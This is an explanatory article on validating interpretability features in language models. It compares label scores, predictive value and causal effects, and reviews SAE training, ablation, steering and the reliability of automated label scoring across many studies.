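# Validating interpretability features by how well they predict model behavior

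## What does it mean to validate a feature?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the finished network does with them. A common approach breaks the network's internal activity into features, each a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for something, and gives every feature a short label in words, such as "Arabic script". (A few networks, the concept bottleneck models, come with labelled concepts built in. In most, someone has to find the features first.)

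A feature's label is a hypothesis, and validating the feature means testing that hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain that the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions, and they list convincing interpretations of networks that later turned out to be false. Researchers can test a label in several ways, and a feature can pass any one of these tests and fail another. They can check whether people can tell from the label when the feature is active, whether the feature's activity predicts what the model will do, or whether altering the feature changes what the model does.

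### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer makes two additions to the running list at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. An attention block adds information from this and earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block adds the result of a computation on the position itself:

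h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention + feedforward

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given token. After the last layer, the model normalises the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z(token)) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

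A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for the French word "le" is 4 higher than that for the English word "the", the model gives "le" about 55 (e⁴) times the probability of "the".

A neuron is a single value inside a feedforward block, just after the block's nonlinear step. Many neurons do not stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing it fire.

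The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but the overlap seldom causes confusion as long as only a few features are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unsettled whether superposition is fundamentally true or merely useful.

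### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation x and computes a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, from which it rebuilds x:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The encoder, E and b, decides how active each feature is. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder, D and c, adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its activity; the direction dᵢ of feature i is the i-th column of D. Training adjusts all four to minimise

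L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the features faithful to the activation. The right-hand term penalizes total activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero. λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity. The standard recipe in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also holds the columns of D at a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the columns of D to match.

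Newer SAEs often change the penalty. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each feature a learned threshold below which its activity counts as zero, and they penalize the number of active features instead of their summed strength. The penalty is then no larger for a strongly active feature than for a weakly active one. For the smallest of their models, they aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token, from dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

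An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and its features cannot account for the part it misses. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured the fit as 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where 1 is an exact match. At the positions they studied, SAEs for a Gemma model scored 0.90 to 0.96, while SAEs for a Llama model scored only 0.26 to 0.55. A negative result about the Llama features is therefore much weaker evidence than one about the Gemma features.

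The SAE's loss doesn't use labels or the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE could therefore learn features that reflect patterns in the training text but have no bearing on the network's function. Because the SAE wasn't trained to fit the model's output, predicting that output is a fair test of its features.

### Tools for reading and altering activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property straight from activations, with no need for a dictionary of features. The researcher collects activations from examples where the property is known, say true and false statements, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

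p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

comes out near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. A penalty on the weights can restrict the probe to a handful of neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses that variant to look for neurons that help tell machine-written text from human writing. An accurate probe shows that the information is there to read. It leaves open whether the model makes any use of it.

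Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

x → x + α dᵢ

The factor α sets the strength. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scale α to each feature, for instance by the feature's maximum activity.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

x → x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

One way to ablate a feature is to set its activation to zero, which changes nothing if the feature is already inactive. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ablate language features by removing everything along the feature's direction: x → x − (d·x) d, where d is scaled to length one. This changes x even when the feature is inactive, and it also removes whatever overlapping features contribute along that direction. Two experiments that both report an "ablation"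 can therefore have removed different things.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces part of the activations for one input with the same part from another:

fᵢ(x) → fᵢ(x′)

Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This method can only find information that differs between the two prompts. Both answers are cities, so the swap cannot show where the network stores the fact that the answer should be a city.

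*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all interventions that replace a neuron's value on one scale, according to how far they move it. If a neuron has one value on a true statement and another on the matching false one, an interchange moves it the whole way from one to the other, and setting it to the midpoint moves it half the way. Setting it to zero may barely move it or move it much too far, depending on where zero lies relative to the two values. An effect size therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement value.

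### Three criteria

The label score measures how well a person or a language model can use a label to tell when the feature is active. In Wang and colleagues' version, a language model writes a label from examples and then predicts which new passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. Other scoring methods can rank the same labels differently.

A feature's predictive value is how accurately its activity predicts some property of the model's output on inputs that weren't used to find the feature. The property might be the language of a reply, or whether the model refuses a request. The researcher records the feature's activity and makes the prediction before seeing the output, without intervening on the model.

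Causal effect is the change in the output when someone alters the feature and leaves everything else alone. With y for any measure of the output, such as the logit of one token,

effect = y(x; do(fᵢ = v)) − y(x)

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Later layers remain free to respond to the new value, and their response counts as part of the effect.

Sharkey and colleagues reduce much of this to the question of whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behavior. This covers predictions about both the unmodified model and the model after its internals have been changed. The two need separate scores because a feature can predict a behavior without causing it, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it.

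A feature's label sometimes matches its effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues found a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature, and a few others, because it was easy to analyse.

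### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has a feature labelled "French text" and 100 new prompts, 50 of them in French.

| | Prompts | Prompt in French | Reply in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 49 | 48 | 45 |
| Feature inactive | 51 | 2 | 1 |

The label fits 97 of the 100 prompts, 48 with the feature active and 49 with it inactive. To forecast the reply, the researcher guesses French when the feature is active and "not French" when it is inactive. This is right for 95 prompts, 45 active and 50 inactive, whereas guessing "not French" every time would be right for 54. When the researcher ablates the feature and runs all the prompts again, one reply changes language.

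The label score could have stayed at 97 even if the forecast had been far worse. If every prompt had ended with an instruction to answer in English, and the model had obeyed while the feature's activity stayed the same, the researcher's rule would have been right only on the 51 inactive prompts.

The forecast would also have stayed at 95 with a useless label, because it never used the label. Say the same feature were labeled "cooking", and 24 of the active prompts and 26 of the inactive ones were about food. The label would then fit the 24 active prompts about food and the 25 inactive prompts about other things, which is 49 in 100, or about as often as a coin toss.

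In the original case, the two scores are linked because the model mostly answers in the language of the prompt. The counts in the table imply that the prompt's language alone predicts the reply's language between 92% and 96% of the time. So the feature, with a predictive value of 95, may do no better than a person who reads only the prompt.

We can't determine the feature's causal effect from either score, because both are measured by observing the model without intervening on it. Suppose the model replies in French when the logit for a French first word minus the logit for an English one is positive. This gap starts at −2, and on a typical French prompt the labelled feature and a second feature, active on the same prompts, each add some amount to it.

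| Added by labelled feature / second feature | Intact | Labelled feature ablated | Second feature ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 / 5.5 | 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 6 / 0 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

Without ablation, all three models give the same replies, with a label score of 97 and a predictive value of 95. Ablating the labelled feature changed only one reply, which rules out the model in which that feature alone makes the replies French, since nearly every French reply would have turned English. The other two models, in which the two features contribute equally or the labelled feature hardly matters, can be distinguished by ablating the second feature. The replies stay French if the features contribute equally, and most turn English if the second feature was almost entirely responsible for the French.

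Counting replies can also miss a large effect that would show up in the logits. With equal shares, ablating the labelled feature cuts the odds of the French word over the English one from 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. But a model that always picks the likelier word still answers in French, so a researcher who only counted replies would find almost no effect.

Real networks complicate matters further because later layers react to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and saw a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, partly making up for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues think such compensation is often in place before anyone intervenes. They studied true-or-false verdicts in four models, where one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components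 that these neurons could reach, 52 opposed the neurons' signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal therefore weakens the opposition too, so the output changes less than it otherwise would, even though no backup component has become active. This could also explain a small ablation effect in the French example.

The second feature has a real counterpart. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Deng and colleagues ablated the two features most specific to French. In some layers, ablating both hurt the model's prediction of French text more than the sum of their separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum. Ablating only one French feature in those layers would therefore have understated the effect of the pair.

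Qian and Scherrer found a starker case in a newer Gemma model working on translation. At each layer they chose three to seven features that they had checked by hand for a link to a language. They tried ablating the features of the original output language, adding those of English, and doing both together. The share of outputs in English stayed at its original level of 0 to 5%. Copying in the whole activation from a run that translated into English raised that share to 76 to 97%, so an intervention at that point could change the language, but the hand-checked features were not enough to do so. Qian and Scherrer caution that they intervened only at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, and that the same features might matter at other positions or in several layers at once.

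## How good are the tests of a feature's label?

A large SAE can have a million features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels and usually grade them too. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looks up 140 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, and finds labels for 113 of them. One small language model wrote all 113 labels, based on the passages that activated each feature most.

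### Writing a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) run a model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens where it is active, and note how active it is on each. Another language model, the explainer, then writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

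The quality of a label depends heavily on which passages the explainer is given. When given only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, the explainer produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from the feature's whole activation range also included cushions, "buff" and the television series *Buffy*. A language model using a label that covered these as well could tell active passages from inactive ones 93% of the time, compared with 74% using the narrower label. For another feature, the strongest activations led to a clear label about food and leftovers that scored 89%, while the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

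### Scoring a label

Automatic scoring began with neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and then graded the labels by simulation. A language model reads the label and a passage and guesses how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses â and the true activations a:

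r = cov(a, â) / (sd(a) × sd(â))

The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and about 0 if they are unrelated. To keep the cost down, researchers usually run simulation on a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the passages that activate the neuron most with random ones. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary for a university course, reports an average score of 0.147 for one layer. OpenAI acknowledged, in an announcement reposted by AI Singapore (2024), that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

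Paulo and colleagues argue that a label for an SAE feature mainly has to specify when the feature is active, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text. Their detection test, the kind that Wang and colleagues use, has a language model predict from the label which passages activate the feature. Their fuzzing test marks some tokens in each passage and has the model judge whether the marked tokens fit the label. Each test costs less than a fifth as much as simulation.

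A detection score is easy to work out by hand. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the scorer sees eight passages and applies two imperfect labels correctly:

| Passage | Feature | Label: the word "stop" | Label: "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now. | active | yes | yes |
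| We don't stop for lunch. | active | yes | yes |
| They won't stop calling. | active | yes | no |
| The rain won't stop. | active | yes | no |
| The bus stop was empty. | inactive | yes | no |
| Add the flour slowly. | inactive | no | no |
| Prices rose in March. | inactive | no | no |
| Her brother lives in Oslo. | inactive | no | no |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive passages. The broad label scores (4/4 + 3/4) / 2 = 0.875, and the narrow label scores (2/4 + 4/4) / 2 = 0.75.

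The broad label gets only the bus stop passage wrong. If that passage were about the weather instead, the label would score a perfect 1. With four passages about bus stops, it would score 0.5, the same as random guessing. Paulo and colleagues draw their inactive passages at random, and few random passages contain the word "stop". They acknowledge that such a test can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context.

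Detection and fuzzing can give the same label very different scores. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. A scorer that sees a marked "is" can confirm that it fits the label, but almost any passage contains a verb of this kind, so the label doesn't help the scorer pick out the passages where the feature is active.

These tests all concern when a feature is active. Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, concerns what the feature does to the output. They let the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature altered, and measure how much likelier a scorer finds the label after reading the altered text:

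score = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

A strong enough intervention can make almost any model produce output that is trivial to describe, so intervention scoring compares only interventions that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, although the label based on its inputs scored only 0.6 in detection. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

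### Agreement with human judges

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.34 and 0.32 for two methods that take less compute. But the scale seems designed for passages in which the feature is active, since the top mark goes to a label that describes the activation of the tokens. The label "the word 'stop'" would get the top mark on every active passage in the table above. Agreement with these ratings therefore doesn't show that a score catches labels that are too broad.

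People and language models agree well when they do exactly the same task. *RouterInterp* (2026), which labels how some models route tokens to specialised subnetworks, found in a small blind study that the language model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test features without using labels. They show a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. A human judge was right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Across 56 features, the human's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a language model's. On a smaller set, the correlation between two humans was 0.87. The humans were the researchers themselves, so other people might do worse. Still, a low label score can evidently result from a poor label, even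 when people find the feature easy to recognise.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A language model that accurately imitates a human rater will also reproduce the flaws of the rating task. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the tasks themselves and shows that nearly all existing scores compare two lists with one entry per input. One list records how active the neuron is, and the other records whether the input fits the label. The methods differ in who or what judges the fit, which inputs they use, and which formula compares the lists.

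Their example is a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

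| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the overly broad label "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and the overly narrow label "dog" scores as well on precision. Researchers commonly show raters the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits, but this measures only recall.

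Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turn this into two tests of a scoring formula. The Missing Labels test starts from a correct label and randomly marks half of the inputs that fit it as not fitting, as if the label were too narrow. The Extra Labels test marks random other inputs as fitting until the number that fit has doubled, as if the label were too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases. A formula passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped.

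| Formula | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails Extra Labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails Extra Labels |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails Extra Labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails Extra Labels |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails Missing Labels |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails Missing Labels |
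| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |

AUC is the chance that a random active input fits the label better than a random inactive one, and F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Plain correlation was also the best of all the formulas at telling right labels from wrong ones on neurons whose correct label was known.

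Most of the failures happen because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages out of a million, and its label fits those 1,000 plus another 1,000 where the feature is inactive. Precision is only 0.5, and the correlation over all million passages is 0.71. But balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because the 1,000 mistakes are only about 0.1% of the 999,000 inactive passages. A test on only the feature's strongest activations would find no mistakes, because the label fits every passage where the feature is active.

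Adding a few random passages barely helps. In a top-and-random test with 25 of each kind, each random passage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the label's twofold error, so the label gets a perfect score in about 98% of tests (0.999²⁵). A label that fits ten times too many passages would still get a perfect score in 80% of them. Even a test with 100 random inactive passages, the number Paulo and colleagues use for detection, would miss the twofold error nine times in ten. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng think this bias explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found many errors in GPT-4 labels that had excellent simulation scores.

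*FADE* (2025) scores labels on four measures, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also adopts. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the label activates the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness and purity compare the feature's activity with a language model's ratings of how well natural text fits the label. Faithfulness measures whether steering with the feature produces text that fits the label. Clarity alone would favour narrow labels, because text written to fit the label "dog" would not reveal that the feature also responds to cats.

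Human raters could also judge every input, for about $600 per neuron and label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper method for vision models. Raters mostly see images that strongly activate the neuron and that, according to an image model called SigLIP, probably fit the label. The method then reweights their answers to correct for this selection.

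Online raters also misjudged about 13% of images. If 1 image in 100 fits the label, a rater with that error rate will flag about 13 wrong images along with the right one. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimates, which cut the cost of scoring 1,000 neuron-label pairs to $720.

The labels did poorly under this stricter test. Labels from the best of five labelling methods had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activity, and labels from the other four averaged 0.12 to 0.16. The best method was the only one designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activity. Oikarinen and colleagues report that human and automatic rankings of the methods matched, but the automatic scorer, SigLIP, had also contributed to the human scores. When its estimates were removed from those scores, the rankings still matched for one vision model, but for the other, one method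 moved from fourth place to second.

### What else moves a score

A score should also stay much the same when someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean perfect repeatability. When each repeat used a fresh random sample of passages where the feature was active, this share was about zero for simulation and 0.07 to 0.18 for detection. The ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

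Average scores over many features were steadier, but the choice of SAE design still affected them less than these details of procedure did. Fuzzing scores were inconsistent when the labels were reworded (0.24 to 0.27), while simulation and detection scores changed little (0.82 to 0.93). Fuzzing was the most sensitive to wording in this study, although it agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study.

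A scorer can do well on a fuzzing test without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, in which inactive GPT-2 passages have 3.6 marked tokens on average and active ones have 1.9. A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen gave this rule the number of marks in an inactive passage, but a rule without that information still scored 0.902 on new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

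The language models show little sign of having taken advantage of this. When Chen evened out the marks, one model's accuracy changed by 0.001. Chen also did not find that such cues put features in the wrong order, though the test may have been too weak to detect it. But the cues do make the level of a score less meaningful, since 0.84 is unimpressive when a rule that ignores the label gets 0.97. Shuffling the labels among features is a useful control. On passages without cues to where the feature was most active, one model's simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so that model must have been using the labels.

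### Features that stay silent

A feature may be inactive on some passages that fit its label, even if the label describes every passage that activates it. For example, a feature labelled "harmful requests" might be active only on harmful requests but inactive on half of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on text similar to the examples that activate it.

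When text fits a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may fail to respond to text that it should. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing the feature without its label. They give a language model 15 passages that activate the feature, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages activate the feature.

In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of their new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages doesn't seem to explain this. In a blind check of 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature, people judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

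Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of missed activations is absorption, in which a "math" feature stays off whenever a more specific "algebra" feature is on, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. The averages exclude features that were too rare or that stopped activating when Tian and colleagues shortened the passages. In the largest SAEs, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample.

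Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested rarer features by paraphrasing texts and checking which features stayed active. Their SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. In GPT-2, as they increased both the number of features and k, the sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95. Some rare features may track wording instead of meaning, and a paraphrase should switch those off.

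When Huang and colleagues varied the two settings separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by about 15 percentage points, while changing the number of features had little effect. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite: sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs and higher in SAEs that allow more features to be active at once. The studies may disagree because they started from different examples. Tian and colleagues began mostly with passages that activated a feature strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues included features that had barely made the top k, and a larger k admits more of these. In their data, paraphrasing switched off 94% of the features closest to the cutoff and under 1% of those farthest from it.

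Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare GPT-2 features from 0.467 to 0.555, but these features still failed to activate on more than 40% of paraphrases. The same training did not improve sensitivity in Gemma.

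## Does a label that fits a feature's inputs describe its effects?

Most label scores measure how well a label fits the text that activates a feature. People also use labels to decide which feature to amplify or ablate when they want to change what a model writes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested both uses of the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

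### Early tests

The researchers first tested whether the labels fit the neurons' inputs. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, whose labels all had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fit the label. The researchers also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels, and the labels fit only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on one instance of "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

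They tested effects with interchange interventions. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years", and the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher replaces the neuron's value with the one it takes on "The year after 2000 is" and checks whether the answer changes to 2001. If it does, the neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses.

The researchers applied this test to groups of neurons, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capital cities. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score for a label that named the relevant concept, by how closely the neuron's activity tracked the concept on the test inputs, and at random. They swapped the values of the top-ranked neurons and counted how often the answer changed as expected. Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except on tasks about numbers. Neurons chosen by activity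 did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect.

Activity on test inputs is also purely observational evidence, so observation was of some use here. The labels may have failed the intervention test because they described the inputs badly. Using neurons as the unit may also have mattered, since the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

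SAE features usually have clearer labels than neurons, but they can still have effects that their labels don't suggest. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments on 29 features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, all with labels related to social bias or politics. Anthropic kept the steering strength between −5 and 5 because the model's general knowledge deteriorated sharply beyond that range. Raising the strength of a feature labelled "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label would suggest. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although the feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration. A feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

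Another feature, "Gender bias awareness", raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature that is active on discussions of gender bias could make a model more biased, less biased, or just quicker to bring the subject up, and the label doesn't specify which. Anthropic points out that it identified the features by the contexts in which they were active, and that there is no inherent reason for their effects to match those contexts. The study can't show how common such mismatches are, because it covers 29 features out of millions and some of the automatic labels may be wrong.

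### Labels based on outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs and effects of about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. They tested labels based on three kinds of evidence.

MaxAct is the usual method, in which a language model writes the label from the passages that activate the feature most.

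VocabProj needs no passages at all. It takes the feature's direction d and applies the last steps of the model to it, the normalisation and the matrix that produces logits:

w = W · LayerNorm(d)

The result w has one entry per vocabulary token. If the feature's direction reached the end of the model unchanged, it would promote the tokens with high entries and suppress those with low entries. A language model then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest.

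TokenChange measures the effect by intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 short random passages, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value, and average the change in each token's logit. They base the label on the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange captures how later layers respond to the feature.

Every label then went through two tests. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. Like the clarity measure in *FADE*, this test is lenient toward labels that are too narrow, and it can also pass labels that are somewhat too broad. But a label fails if its feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, so scores can be well below 50%.

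For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature fixed at each of four values, producing 12 short texts. The researchers did the same with two random features, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right one time in three.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The first three columns are for SAE features and the last is for neurons.

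| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Gemma 2 2B, feedforward | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, one new label | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
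| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The gap between input and output results is largest for the Llama neurons. Their MaxAct labels passed the input test 85.6% of the time but did little better than guessing on the output test. Judging by the input test, which is fairly easy, the labels didn't fail because they misdescribed the inputs. Labels based on outputs didn't do very well on the output test either, passing at most 45.8% of the time. Many single neurons may have no effect that a short label could capture.

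Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that, in every model, MaxAct labels describe inputs better and labels from the other two methods describe outputs better. Their scores support the claim about inputs but don't fully support the claim about outputs. In the Llama residual stream, MaxAct labels did about as well on outputs as TokenChange labels and better than VocabProj labels. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the three methods' output scores were within 1.3 points of each other. So for some sets of features, a label based on inputs describes the effects about as well as a label based on outputs.

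Combining the evidence helped more consistently. In Gemma's residual stream, a label based on all three kinds of evidence passed the output test 64.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for MaxAct, and it did better on the input test too. The improvement is larger than it looks, because some passes are lucky guesses. If a share s of the labels let the judge identify the right texts and the judge guesses on the rest, the score is

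s + (1 − s)/3

s is then about 24% for a score of 49.2% and about 47% for a score of 64.9%. By this estimate, combining the evidence roughly doubled the share of labels that described the feature's effect well enough to recognise it. Joining the three finished labels end to end raised the output score a little further in all four columns but lowered the input score, in one case from 55.7% to 31.6%.

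Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma features, and their ratings broadly agreed with these results. They rated MaxAct labels above VocabProj labels for describing inputs but below them for describing outputs, and they rated the combined labels highest on both.

Having a stronger model write the labels improves their input scores much more than their output scores. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and on newer labels by GPT-5. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the GPT-5 labels raised the input score from 62.7% to 77.0%, but the output score only from 62.7% to 63.3%. Across six layers in three models, the average gain was about 13 points on inputs and 3 on outputs. The stronger model evidently learns more from the activating passages, but mostly about the passages rather than the feature's effects.

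The output test may not reproduce what a feature does in its usual context. A feature for legal contracts, for example, would normally be inactive after "I think", but the test forces it on there. Two of the four values are also negative, which can push the text away from the feature's concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy.

### How inputs and effects are related

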